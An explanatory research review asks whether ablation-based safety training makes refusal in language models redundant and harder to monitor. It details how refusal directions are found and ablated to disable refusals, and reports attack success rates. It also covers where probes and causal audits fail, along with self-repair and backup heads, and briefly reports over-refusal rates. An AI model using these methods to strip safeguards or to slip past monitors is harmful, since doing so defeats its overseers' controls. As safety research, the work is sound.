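# Does ablation-based safety training create redundant safety mechanisms that are harder to monitor?

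## What is ablation-based safety training, and what is the worry about it?

Ablation-based safety training is a form of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) that teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests even when part of its usual refusal mechanism is removed. The trainer finds an internal feature that controls refusal, removes it as the model runs, and adjusts the model until it refuses without it. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, argued that very different attacks get harmful answers out of chat models by suppressing the same feature, and they defend against these attacks by training the model to withstand that loss. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, repeat the process for ten rounds, each time removing all the refusal features found so far.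 They want refusal to be "fail-closed", like a system that denies access when part of it breaks.

The worry is that a model trained this way may come to refuse through several overlapping mechanisms, which would make it harder to attack but also harder to monitor from the inside. The feature that used to track refusal might then account for only part of it, and removing that feature in a test might not change the model's behaviour at all. Nearly all the direct evidence concerns refusal in openly available models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, so it does not settle what would happen in much larger models or with other safety behaviours such as honesty.

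### How a transformer works, and how it learns to refuse

Chat models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token position, the network keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream, which has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the description of the stream that most later work uses. The stream starts as a vector representing the token, and each layer reads from it and adds its result back in.

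A layer has two parts. Its attention heads work in parallel, independently of one another, and move information from one token position to another. Its multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a block of simple units called neurons that transforms the information at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the step for layer *l* as

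*h*ₗ = *h*ₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(*h*ₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(*h*′ₗ)

where *h*ₗ₋₁ is the stream entering the layer and *h*′ₗ is the stream just after the attention heads have added their output. (The formula omits a rescaling step.) Followed back to the start, it makes the stream at any depth equal to the original token vector plus everything that every head and MLP has written since.

The contributions to the residual stream are added together, so an experimenter can ablate one by subtracting it and let the rest of the computation continue. Information stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it, and a later layer can write it again. Removing information at one layer therefore doesn't guarantee that it stays removed.

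A model that has only learned to predict text refuses unreliably. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, gave the base version of Llama-3.1-8B a set of harmful prompts, some plain and some disguised, and got harmful answers to 65.5% of them. Refusal training brings the figure down. In its simplest form, as Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, describe it, the trainer fine-tunes the model on harmful queries paired with refusals. For a request *x* and a refusal text *y*, the training minimises

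−Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎)

so that each token *y*ₜ of the refusal becomes more probable given the request and the tokens before it. Little data can go a long way. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a training mix with about 5% refusal pairs is often enough to produce safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts.

Other methods train the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, or on written reasoning about why a request is harmful. On the prompts just mentioned, Nguyen and colleagues measured a harmful-answer rate of 34.3% after plain fine-tuning, 6.7% after training with reasoning and 1.2% after training on preferences. All three versions also refused between 34% and 60% of harmless requests that merely look dangerous, compared with 6% for the base model. Xue and colleagues trace this problem, called over-refusal, to training examples that contain harmless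 cues alongside harmful ones, so the model learns to refuse when it sees either.

The formula above scores the model's output and does not specify how refusal should work inside the model. Coalson and Hong start from the point that engineers design the failure modes of an ordinary safety system, whereas the internal form of refusal in a language model is whatever training produces. That form can vary with the training method. In Llama-3.1-8B, Nguyen and colleagues found that the component with the largest effect on refusal was an attention head after plain fine-tuning, but an MLP after training with reasoning.

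### Finding the refusal direction and removing it

The feature that ablation-based training usually removes is a direction in the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, located it by a method called difference in means. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the residual stream at the tokens just after the instruction, averaged each group, and subtracted:

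*r* = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

Each combination of layer and those token positions gives one candidate. The researchers kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts with the least effect on other behaviour, and rescaled it to length 1.

Suppose, for illustration, that the stream held only three numbers. Let the mean on harmful prompts be (4, 1, 5) and the mean on harmless prompts (1, 1, 1). The difference is (3, 0, 4), which has length 5, so the unit direction is *r* = (0.6, 0, 0.8). A new harmful prompt produces the activation *h* = (2, 7, 6). Its component along *r*, the dot product *r*·*h*, is 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 7 + 0.8 × 6 = 6. Ablation subtracts exactly that component:

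*h*′ = *h* − *r*(*r*·*h*) = (2, 7, 6) − 6 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (−1.6, 7, 1.2)

The new vector has no component along *r*, since 0.6 × (−1.6) + 0.8 × 1.2 = 0. The middle number, in which harmful and harmless prompts did not differ on average, stays at 7. Ablating *r* does not change anything the model stores at right angles to it.

However, ablation sets the component along *r* to 0, while the harmless mean in this example has a component of 1.4, so an ablated harmful prompt still differs from a typical harmless one. Mueller (2024) notes in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that researchers generally consider it unprincipled to set a component's activation to zero unless zero is its natural resting value, because this may put the model in a state it would never reach by itself.

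Arditi and colleagues apply the subtraction at every layer and every token position, so that no later layer can write the direction back. They also do the reverse and add *r* to the stream on harmless prompts. Both tests are needed to call *r* a refusal direction, because a difference in means shows only where two sets of activations lie apart, and harmful prompts may also differ from harmless ones in vocabulary or topic. In 13 open chat models, removing *r* stopped the model refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

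Ablation-based training applies this operation in the training loop. The loss on harmful requests is the same sum of log-probabilities as before, but the model has to produce the refusal with the direction removed.

### The worry as a chain of claims

The case for concern runs through five claims:

1. A model with ordinary refusal training refuses by means of a few internal parts.
2. Training it without those parts makes it build others.
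3. The old and new parts together are redundant, meaning that the model can lose some of them and still refuse.
4. Redundancy makes the model harder to attack.
5. Redundancy makes the model harder to monitor.

Refusal may not depend on only a few parts of the model. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that removing one direction was enough to suppress refusal in the smaller Qwen3 models, but not in those with 8 billion parameters or more. If that is typical of larger models, a training method that removes one direction removes less of the refusal mechanism than its designers think.

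Ablating a feature during training also does not force the model to develop a new safety mechanism. The model can satisfy the training objective by refusing almost everything, which is why Coalson and Hong also train on harmless prompts and penalise drift from the original model's answers. It might also shift the old feature to a direction just outside what the ablation removes. The shifted feature would look new in a search for directions but work much as before.

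Even if new parts do appear, they may share a weak point with the old ones. For example, if two refusal features both depend on a single earlier computation that recognises harm, both will fail when that computation fails. This could also limit how much robustness the training adds, because a harmful request disguised well enough to pass as harmless would not activate any of the refusal features, however many there are.

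The claim about monitoring is the least obvious of the five. Redundancy could even make monitoring easier, because a signal that a model carries in several places gives an observer several chances to read it. But Coalson and Hong observed that in Llama3-8B, the last five of the ten directions they found during training showed almost no activation on any of the harmful or attack prompts they tried. They think the later rounds likely pushed refusal into mechanisms that a search for linear directions cannot capture. If so, the model could have safety mechanisms that produce no signal for a monitor to read in normal use.

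### Probes and causal audits

"Monitoring" covers two activities that redundancy may affect differently. One is reading a signal, usually with a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise some property from a model's internal activations. Researchers first used probes in the lab to find out what information a network contains. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers have since turned them into active safety monitors.

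*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe with about 350,000 parameters that reads the activations of a much larger model, Beam-501B-A23B, at every token. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in test conversations when set to flag at most 5% of a collection of benign conversations. A separate language model that read the text caught 72.7%. The probe needs little extra computation because it reuses what the model has already computed. It detects harmful cyber requests and harmful assistance with them rather than refusal, but the same principle applies to detecting refusal.

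The other activity is a causal audit, in which an auditor removes or changes a part of the model and measures the effect to find out what produces a behaviour. Barez and colleagues call a set of parts necessary for a behaviour if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour when everything outside it is neutralised. They add that strict necessity and sufficiency are often hard to achieve, in part because many behaviours have several redundant pathways.

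Probing a part of a model and changing its activations can give conflicting results about its role. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports an example in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, changing the activations at the objects' positions flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from those positions, but changing the activations there no longer affected the answer.

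In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) looked for the same split in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They broke its activations down into thousands of features and ranked them by how closely they aligned with a truth probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists. Removing features on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, while removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%. On statements not used for the ranking, the gap was much smaller, 12.2% against 8.5%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the distinction exists than of how large it is.

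An operator who wants an alarm may be able to use a probe that reads a by-product of the real mechanism, as long as the by-product stays correlated with what the operator cares about. An auditor needs more than that to find out why a model refuses, or whether it would still refuse after some change. Redundancy might therefore make the audit unreliable without affecting the alarm. Barez and colleagues give the reason in discussing a technique that erases probed information and then checks the model's behaviour. Unchanged behaviour does not prove that the model ignored the information, because another copy or another route may have preserved the result.

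### Two pathways, four arrangements

These differences show up in a toy model that has two refusal pathways, A and B, and refuses whenever their contributions total at least 2. Both contribute 0 on harmless requests. For four arrangements, the table gives the contributions on a harmful request, the effect of removing one pathway, and the reading of a probe on one pathway.

| Arrangement | A and B | Intact total | After removing A | After removing B | Probe on A | Probe on B |
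|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 3 and 0.5 | 3.5: refuses | 0.5: complies | 3: refuses | 3 | 0.5 |
| Distributed, not redundant | 1.2 and 1.2 | 2.4: refuses | 1.2: complies | 1.2: complies | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Redundant | 3 and 3 | 6: refuses | 3: refuses | 3: refuses | 3 | 3 |
| Dormant backup | 3 and 0 | 3: refuses | 3: refuses, because B rises to 3 | 3: refuses | 3 | 0, rising to 3 without A |

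The literature does not always distinguish "distributed" behaviour, which is spread over many parts, from "redundant" behaviour, which survives the loss of some of those parts. When two pathways contribute 1.2 each, refusal is fully distributed but not redundant. Losing either pathway ends it, so it is more fragile than in the concentrated model.

Nguyen and colleagues describe refusal in two of their Gemma-2-9B models as uniform and "redundant" because every component they tested had a sizeable effect. This shows that refusal is spread widely across the components, but not that the models would still refuse after losing some of them. Coalson and Hong distinguish these two properties more carefully. They write that refusal in ordinary chat models involves several features, but that any redundancy among them is "not functional", because removing one direction still disables refusal.

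An audit that removes one pathway at a time gives the right answer for the concentrated and distributed models but the wrong one for the redundant model. Removing only A or only B from the redundant model changes nothing, so an auditor who stopped there would conclude that neither is involved in refusal. In the terms of Barez and colleagues, each is sufficient for refusal, but neither is necessary. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and Mueller illustrates it with two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock would have broken the bottle, so its breaking doesn't depend on either throw alone.

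Recording the total instead of the yes-or-no outcome would recover part of the audit. When both pathways are active, removing either one lowers the total from 6 to 3, a clear sign that both contribute. But this measurement also fails when B is a dormant backup, because the total is 3 both before and after A is removed, and removing B alone changes nothing.

Mueller calls such cases preemption and holds that simple ablation would reveal the active cause but miss the backup. That is true when the backup compensates for only part of the loss, but when it compensates for all of it, as in the table, ablation misses the active pathway too. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that compensation can hide both parts in this way. They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant part under any score based only on that part's measurements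 in the intact model. The difference appears only after the primary pathway is removed.

A probe can work even when a pathway contributes less than 2, because it only needs harmful requests to produce different readings from harmless ones. With little noise, even the 0.5 from the minor pathway in the concentrated model would be enough. The redundant model is the easiest to probe, since either pathway gives a reading of 3. The dormant backup is hard to probe because B would read 0 for both harmful and harmless requests, so a probe trained on it would have no difference to learn.

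If an attack suppresses A in the concentrated model, the model starts to comply and the probe on A falls to 0 at the same time, so both the refusal and the monitoring fail. In the redundant model, the probe also falls to 0, but the model still refuses. The operator misses the attack, but the model gives no harmful answer.

Slow damage is harder to notice. If later fine-tuning wore B down from 3 to 0 in the redundant model, the model would still refuse and the probe on A would still read 3. Only measuring B or removing A again would reveal that the safety margin was gone.

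The pathways in real models are not labelled, and their parts interact in ways that a sum of two numbers leaves out. It is also unclear how often the redundant arrangement occurs naturally. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, although there were examples of backups. When several parts of a network contribute to the same result, he expects each of them usually to add a measurable share, which would let an audit find them one by one.

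## How concentrated is refusal before this kind of training?

Removing one well-chosen direction from the residual stream ends most refusals in most of the open chat models that researchers have tested. By that measure, refusal is concentrated before any ablation-based training begins, but it looks more spread out when researchers count other units. The same kinds of models can contain several refusal directions and hundreds or thousands of refusal features, and often no single attention head seems to matter. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because many parts of the model can write to the same direction.

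### One direction in thirteen models

Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in 13 models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, these models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Adding the direction at a single layer was enough to make them refuse harmless instructions too. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

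The effect of removing the direction depended on the model and the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. The researchers made an equivalent edit to the weights of several models and gave them 159 harmful requests. The attack success rate was between 78% and 84% in three Qwen models. In the Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, it was 22.6%, 6.9% and 4.4% with the default system prompt, and 79.9%, 61.0% and 62.9% without it. The Llama-2 system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but further tests suggested that its content alone did not explain the gap. This looks like an early sign of a second route to refusal, since most attacks on Llama-2 with the system prompt still failed after the direction was removed from the whole network. The evidence is indirect because a confused or evasive reply also lowers the success rate.

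Removing the direction had little effect on capability. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell in all five models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Many of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to topics that models refuse. The small effect on capability matters because if the edit had badly damaged the models, we could learn little about refusal from their failure to refuse.

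Arditi and colleagues present the result as an existence proof and leave open whether the direction represents refusal itself or something like "harm" or "danger". They extracted the direction at one layer but removed it at all of them, so the result doesn't show that refusal is located in one layer. A July 2026 replication on Llama-3.1-8B instead removed each layer's own difference-in-means direction, with a success rate of 97%. The rate was 98% when the removal skipped layer 12, where the direction had the strongest effect.

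The experiment cannot show that the layers hold redundant copies of refusal. Whatever layer 12 leaves in the stream passes to layer 13, where the next subtraction can remove it, so sparing one layer barely weakens the ablation. To test for redundancy, researchers would have to disable refusal at some layers and check whether the others could still produce it.

### Several directions, but little redundancy

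The difference in means may not be the only direction that controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner et al., 2025) used gradient descent to search for others. The method started from a random vector and adjusted it until removing it made the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. Removing the resulting directions disabled refusal about as well as removing the difference in means, and did 40% less damage to TruthfulQA scores on average.

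The same search can look for a whole region of refusal directions, which the researchers call a concept cone. Given perpendicular unit vectors *b*₁ to *b*ₙ, the cone contains every direction of the form

*r* = λ₁*b*₁ + λ₂*b*₂ + … + λₙ*b*ₙ, with every λ at least 0 and at least one above 0.

Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As they added dimensions, more of the directions they sampled from the cone worked poorly. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions.

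A model can have a refusal cone, which contains infinitely many refusal directions, even if it has only one refusal mechanism. Suppose the stream holds two numbers, *x* and *y*, and the model refuses whenever 0.6*x* + 0.8*y* is at least 3.5. A harmful prompt produces (3, 4), which scores 5, so the model refuses. Removing the direction (1, 0) leaves (0, 4), which scores 3.2. Removing (0, 1) leaves (3, 0), which scores 1.8. Both scores are below 3.5, so either removal ends refusal. Removing any direction between the two also ends refusal, so this single rule produces a two-dimensional refusal cone.

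Wollschläger and colleagues also found that perpendicular directions can affect each other. In Gemma 2 2B, removing a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means weakened the difference-in-means direction in later layers, and removing the difference-in-means direction likewise weakened the perpendicular one. They therefore set a stricter condition, representational independence, which requires that removing either direction leave the other's alignment with the activations unchanged at every layer.

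Several directions passed this test. Each new one was less effective than the last, but removing it still disabled refusal far more often than removing a random direction. In Gemma 2 2B, the success rate rose steadily as more of these directions were removed together, and with four or more it exceeded the rate from removing the difference-in-means direction. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers produced no such increase.

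This is good evidence that refusal draws on several separate signals, but not that they back each other up. In the two-number example, *x* and *y* are also separate signals, since removing one leaves the other unchanged. The rule adds them together, though, so the model stops refusing when it loses either one, which makes refusal distributed but not redundant. The researchers also note that they fitted every direction to the same target answers, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

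Coalson and Hong call models of this kind "fail-open" because a partial failure leads to compliance. They tested this diagnosis on 200 harmful prompts by removing either the difference-in-means direction or the one from the gradient search. The table shows attack success rates before their own training.

| Model | Nothing removed | Difference-in-means direction removed | Gradient-search direction removed |
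|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 1.0% | 66.5% | 63.5% |
| Llama3-8B | 2.5% | 92.0% | 93.0% |
| Gemma2-2B | 2.0% | 91.0% | 93.0% |
| Gemma2-9B | 1.5% | 60.0% | 44.0% |

Prompt-based attacks also weaken the refusal direction, as Yu and colleagues argued. Coalson and Hong measured activation along the difference-in-means refusal direction under six such attacks, and all six reduced it substantially, by up to 83%.

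Coalson and Hong's conclusion that the redundancy is not functional fits Llama3-8B and Gemma2-2B almost perfectly. It is too strong for Gemma2-9B, which still gave no harmful answer to 56% of the harmful requests after the direction found by gradient search was removed. Some of those replies may have been incoherent, but others may have been refusals produced by parts of the model that the ablation missed. Partial redundancy that varies in amount between models would explain the table better.

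### Features that stay silent until others are removed

Researchers using finer tools have found something like backups inside ordinary models. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to break refusal into features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 861 harmful prompts, they collected the features most closely aligned with the refusal direction, then discarded those whose removal barely changed the probability that the reply would begin with "I", as refusals often do.

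Over all the prompts, this left 110 distinct features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. Removing them produced harmful answers to 70% of the prompts in Llama (roughly 600) and 33% in Gemma (roughly 280). But 77 of the Llama features and 1,656 of the Gemma features had been inactive on the prompts for which they seemed critical, so setting them to zero should have changed nothing. When the researchers removed only the other features, the number of prompts that got harmful answers dropped to 372 in Llama and 103 in Gemma.

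The silent features must have become active once the others were removed. This resembles the dormant backup in the toy model, and it appeared in models with no ablation-based training. It may be self-repair, in which some models compensate within a single forward pass without being trained to.

However, these features are not necessarily a second refusal mechanism. Prakash and colleagues chose candidates that were close to the refusal direction, so the active and silent features may be different pieces of the same direction. Results on Gemma-2-2B suggest this: Coalson and Hong had a 91% success rate when they removed the whole direction, while Prakash and colleagues had 33% when they removed the individual features, although the two teams used different prompts. It is also unclear what many of the features contribute, since some encode harm or violence but most concern programming constructs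 and punctuation.

### Which heads and MLPs carry refusal?

A refusal direction shows what the model represents, but not which parts of the model produce that representation. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) scored each attention head by the size of its output along the refusal direction, then switched off the highest-scoring heads, chosen separately for each prompt. In four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, switching off a moderate number of heads substantially raised the share of harmful answers. With 50 of its 1,024 heads off, Llama-3-8B gave a detailed answer to a request it had previously refused.

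Turning off more heads damaged more than refusal. Once about 200 were off, outputs became very short or incoherent. Qwen-7B replied that it was not sure what the user meant in 46% of cases with 200 heads off, compared with none with 50 off. A safety classifier may count such replies as safe even though the model has not recognised any harm.

In contrast, *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) reports that removing up to 20 supposed safety heads changed at most one refusal in each of three models. Both studies included Llama-3-8B, so differences between models cannot fully explain the disagreement. The choice of heads is a more likely reason. Huang and colleagues selected heads that write along the refusal direction, most of them in the middle and upper layers. *Attention Is Where You Attack* places four of its top five heads for Llama-3-8B in the first layer, where the model has barely begun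 to process the request. The studies also removed different numbers of heads, and 20 may be too few. A fair comparison would remove equal numbers of heads under both rankings, using the same model and prompts.

A third measure scores a head by what happens when it is missing. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes this score, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2024, as the average over harmful prompts *x* of

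max(0, *P*(refusal | *x*) − *P*(refusal | *x*, head removed)).

Zhou and colleagues then built up a set of heads one by one to maximize the total score, and they also found that safety was concentrated in a small share of heads. According to Huang and colleagues, those heads lie mainly in early layers, so both methods show that few heads matter but locate them in different places. Like any test of one part at a time, the score misses redundancy, because two heads that can each sustain refusal alone both score 0. Building up a set can reveal such a pair only if the search adds one of the heads despite its score of 0.

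That blind spot may matter in practice. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that removing any one of the 336 attention heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B left the refusal rate at 100%, as did removing a whole layer of attention. The researchers confirmed that these removals changed the model's output scores. Broader removals made the model respond to both harmful and harmless prompts with gibberish. Either the remaining heads compensate for those removed, or refusal in this model depends mostly on its MLPs, which the experiment left intact.

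The second possibility is plausible because refusal can depend heavily on a small set of MLP components. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports removing between about 7,700 and 10,400 of the highest-scoring MLP entries from three models. Explicit refusals fell from 55% to 0% in Llama-3-8B, from 61% to 0.6% in Qwen-2.5-7B and from 36% to 0.6% in a Mistral model. Removing random sets of the same size had much less effect in Llama and did not reduce refusals in Mistral. But it cut refusals to 23% in Qwen, so part of the drop there probably reflects general damage to the model. The comparison used only one random set per model.

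### How the original training changes the starting point

Nguyen and colleagues applied their three training methods to three base models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. They estimated each component's effect by swapping its activations between runs on harmful and harmless prompts, and found that how refusal was arranged depended on both the model and the method.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the attention head that dominated after plain fine-tuning works against refusal, with an effect of −0.33 on the study's scale. Removing it would not help an attacker, so a concentrated effect is not always a weak point. The late MLP that dominated after training with reasoning promotes refusal, with an effect of +0.90. After preference training, the effect was spread over several MLPs.

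The other two models did not follow this sequence. In Qwen3-8B, MLPs dominated under all three methods. In Gemma-2-9B, every component tested had an effect between +0.24 and +0.47 after plain fine-tuning or preference training, but the effects were uneven after training with reasoning. The comparison of methods is also not perfectly controlled. Preference training needs pairs of answers, so the researchers had to use a different mix of data for it.

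*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether refusal survives the removal of a direction, which swapping activations one component at a time does not show. It used versions of the small model SmolLM2-1.7B from an earlier project, Safety Pretraining, that differ in the safety measures applied to their pretraining data. One version learned from filtered text in which unsafe passages had been rewritten as educational or cautionary ones. It refused more harmful prompts than any other version at first, but complied with many of them after the removal. Another version also learned from tags marking harmful text and from examples of refusals. It still refused most of the 50 harmful prompts after the removal, and its refusals fell the least of any version.

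Agnihotri and colleagues infer that the combined recipe spreads safety signals more widely through the model. But they measured only refusals, and a model that kept refusing may have done so because their procedure removed the wrong direction. As they describe it, they centred the harmful and harmless activations each on their own mean, then took the main axis of the remaining variation. Centring the groups separately subtracts the difference between their means, which is what Arditi and colleagues use as the refusal direction.

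The same doubt applies to Qwen3-14B, which lost no refusals in their test, while Llama-3.3-70B lost many. But *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* also found that removing one direction was not enough in the larger Qwen3 models, which gives the Qwen3-14B result some independent support. Size alone is unlikely to be the reason, because Arditi and colleagues disabled most refusals in an older Qwen model with 72 billion parameters by removing a single direction. Something in the newer models' design or training probably explains the difference.

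## Do language models compensate for removed parts without being trained to?

They often do, though rarely in full. When an experimenter removes an attention head or a whole layer, later parts of the model frequently change what they write to the residual stream, so the output changes less than the lost contribution would suggest. This effect is called self-repair. It happens within a single forward pass (one run of the model from input to output) while the weights stay fixed, so it involves no learning, unlike an injured brain's recovery.

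Self-repair in ordinary models is the baseline for judging ablation-based safety training. If ordinary models already compensate for removed parts, a specially trained model that still behaves safely after an ablation may do so partly because of an ability it had before that training.

### Three name movers and eight backups

The best-known case comes from GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how it completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured the model's margin, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. Over 100,000 such sentences, the margin averaged 3.56, and the model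 preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

Some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others, acting at the end of the sentence, use this to steer attention away from "John". Three "name-mover" heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. To check that these heads copy names, the researchers fed them the internal vectors of various names. The same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads lower the logit of the copied name.

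Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers at once. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names, which keeps the grammatical information but removes the name's identity. The margin fell by only 5%. When they repeated their search in the damaged model, they found other heads writing the name to the output and labelled the eight strongest "backup" name movers.

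Gong and colleagues later measured this compensation in more detail. On their prompts, the intact model's margin was 2.57. Removing the three name movers lowered it by only 0.28, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the two separate removals. That ratio would be 1 if the groups worked independently.

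They also removed the name movers while holding the backups at their original outputs, so the backups could not respond. This lowered the margin by 0.57, so the backups' response does contribute to the answer. The drop is only about half of the 1.11 by which the backups' contribution had grown, perhaps because other parts adjusted when the backups could not.

The "backup" heads were only partly idle in the intact model, where as a group they already supported the correct name. Four of the eight behaved much like ordinary name movers, two copied both names equally, and two favoured the wrong name. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, report that the backup heads also move names in other text without any ablation. The heads began to do so on these sentences too when given the residual stream that the name movers usually read.

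A model could therefore acquire backups without any pressure to prepare for damage, if heads that it needs for different kinds of text overlap on some tasks. Wang and colleagues similarly think that training is unlikely to select for perfectly redundant modules, and that redundancy more likely appears when researchers study only a small part of what a model does.

### The Hydra effect

GPT-2 small is tiny and the name task is artificial. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts. In one, the model has to complete a sentence about the sport Honus Wagner plays professionally, and the correct answer is baseball.

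They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they replace the layer's output and let the rest of the model run. They used 15 replacements, each taken from the same layer's output on another prompt in the dataset.

The total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect, because later layers also lose information they would have used. In most layers McGrath and colleagues found the reverse. Suppose a layer adds 0.5 to the logit of the answer, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Later parts must then have made up the other 0.3:

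compensation = change in the logit − change in the removed part's direct effect = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

The compensation had two sources. After the researchers removed the attention heads of layer 18, those of layer 20 contributed much more to the answer, while other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. The second source was late MLPs that normally suppress the top answer. They suppressed it less after a layer supporting that answer was removed.

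Together these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where compensation was strongest. From layer 14 onwards, compensation was smaller than the loss on average. The balance between the two sources also shifted with depth. At layer 23 of 32, compensation explained 92% of the variation in how later layers responded, and almost all of it came from MLPs suppressing the logit less, rather than from another part taking over.

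The most important detail for safety training is that this model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network at each training step and so rewards the network for coping without them. Wang and colleagues had suggested that dropout caused the backups in GPT-2 small. McGrath and colleagues found compensation without it, and they conclude that they have disproved the suggestion.

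That conclusion goes a little too far. Their result shows that a model can develop self-repair without dropout, but dropout may still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2 small. Neither team trained the same model with and without dropout. That comparison would help predict the effect of ablation-based safety training, which resembles dropout aimed at one chosen feature.

It is also unclear why ordinary training would produce self-repair, since a model in normal use never loses a layer. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training updates may occasionally break a component, and that this "natural dropout" would favour networks that can tolerate the damage, but they did not test this.

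### Repair without a replacement

Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair extends beyond selected tasks. They removed single attention heads, a much smaller intervention than removing a layer, and used ordinary text from The Pile, the dataset used to train the Pythia models. For most Pythia models, they used a million tokens. They focused on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect.

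Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but removing a head usually still made predictions worse. The amount of repair also varied widely. For the same head, later parts of the model might make up for almost none of the damage on one token and more than all of it on another, so that the model predicted better without the head. Rushing and Nanda doubt that such a noisy phenomenon has a single clean explanation, but they identify two mechanisms that contribute to it.

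One is LayerNorm, a step that rescales the residual stream before the model converts it into logits. In essence, it divides the stream by a number *S* proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head tends to shorten the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number *S*′, and everything that remains grows. The change in the logit of the correct token is

Δlogit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × logit + (*S*/*S*′) × Δdirect

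Suppose a token's logit is 15 and one head contributes 0.5 of it. If removing the head makes *S*/*S*′ equal to 1.02, the remaining 14.5 is scaled up to 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.50, so the rescaling offsets more than half of the loss even though no other part of the model has taken over the head's function.

This explains why Pythia-1B showed some repair even after heads in its last layer were removed, with no later head or MLP to compensate. On average across many layers, the rescaling offset about 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda call this number directional rather than precise, partly because they had to cap extreme values to compute it. In places they also describe the 30% as a share of the repair, which would be a smaller amount.

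The results also depend on how the experimenter removes the head. For one head in Pythia-160M, the scale ratio exceeded 1 on about 91% of tokens when the researchers replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and on every token when they set the output to zero. Zeroing another head sometimes raised the correct token's logit even where that head had been helping.

Removing a refusal direction has a similar side effect. Subtracting a vector's component along one direction shortens the vector, unless that component was already zero. In the three-number example from the first section, ablation changes the activation from (2, 7, 6) to (−1.6, 7, 1.2) and reduces its length from 9.4 to 7.3, so a later normalisation step would enlarge what is left by about 30%. The effect should usually be much smaller in a real residual stream with thousands of dimensions, but a model's behaviour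 after such an ablation may still partly reflect the amplification of the remaining components.

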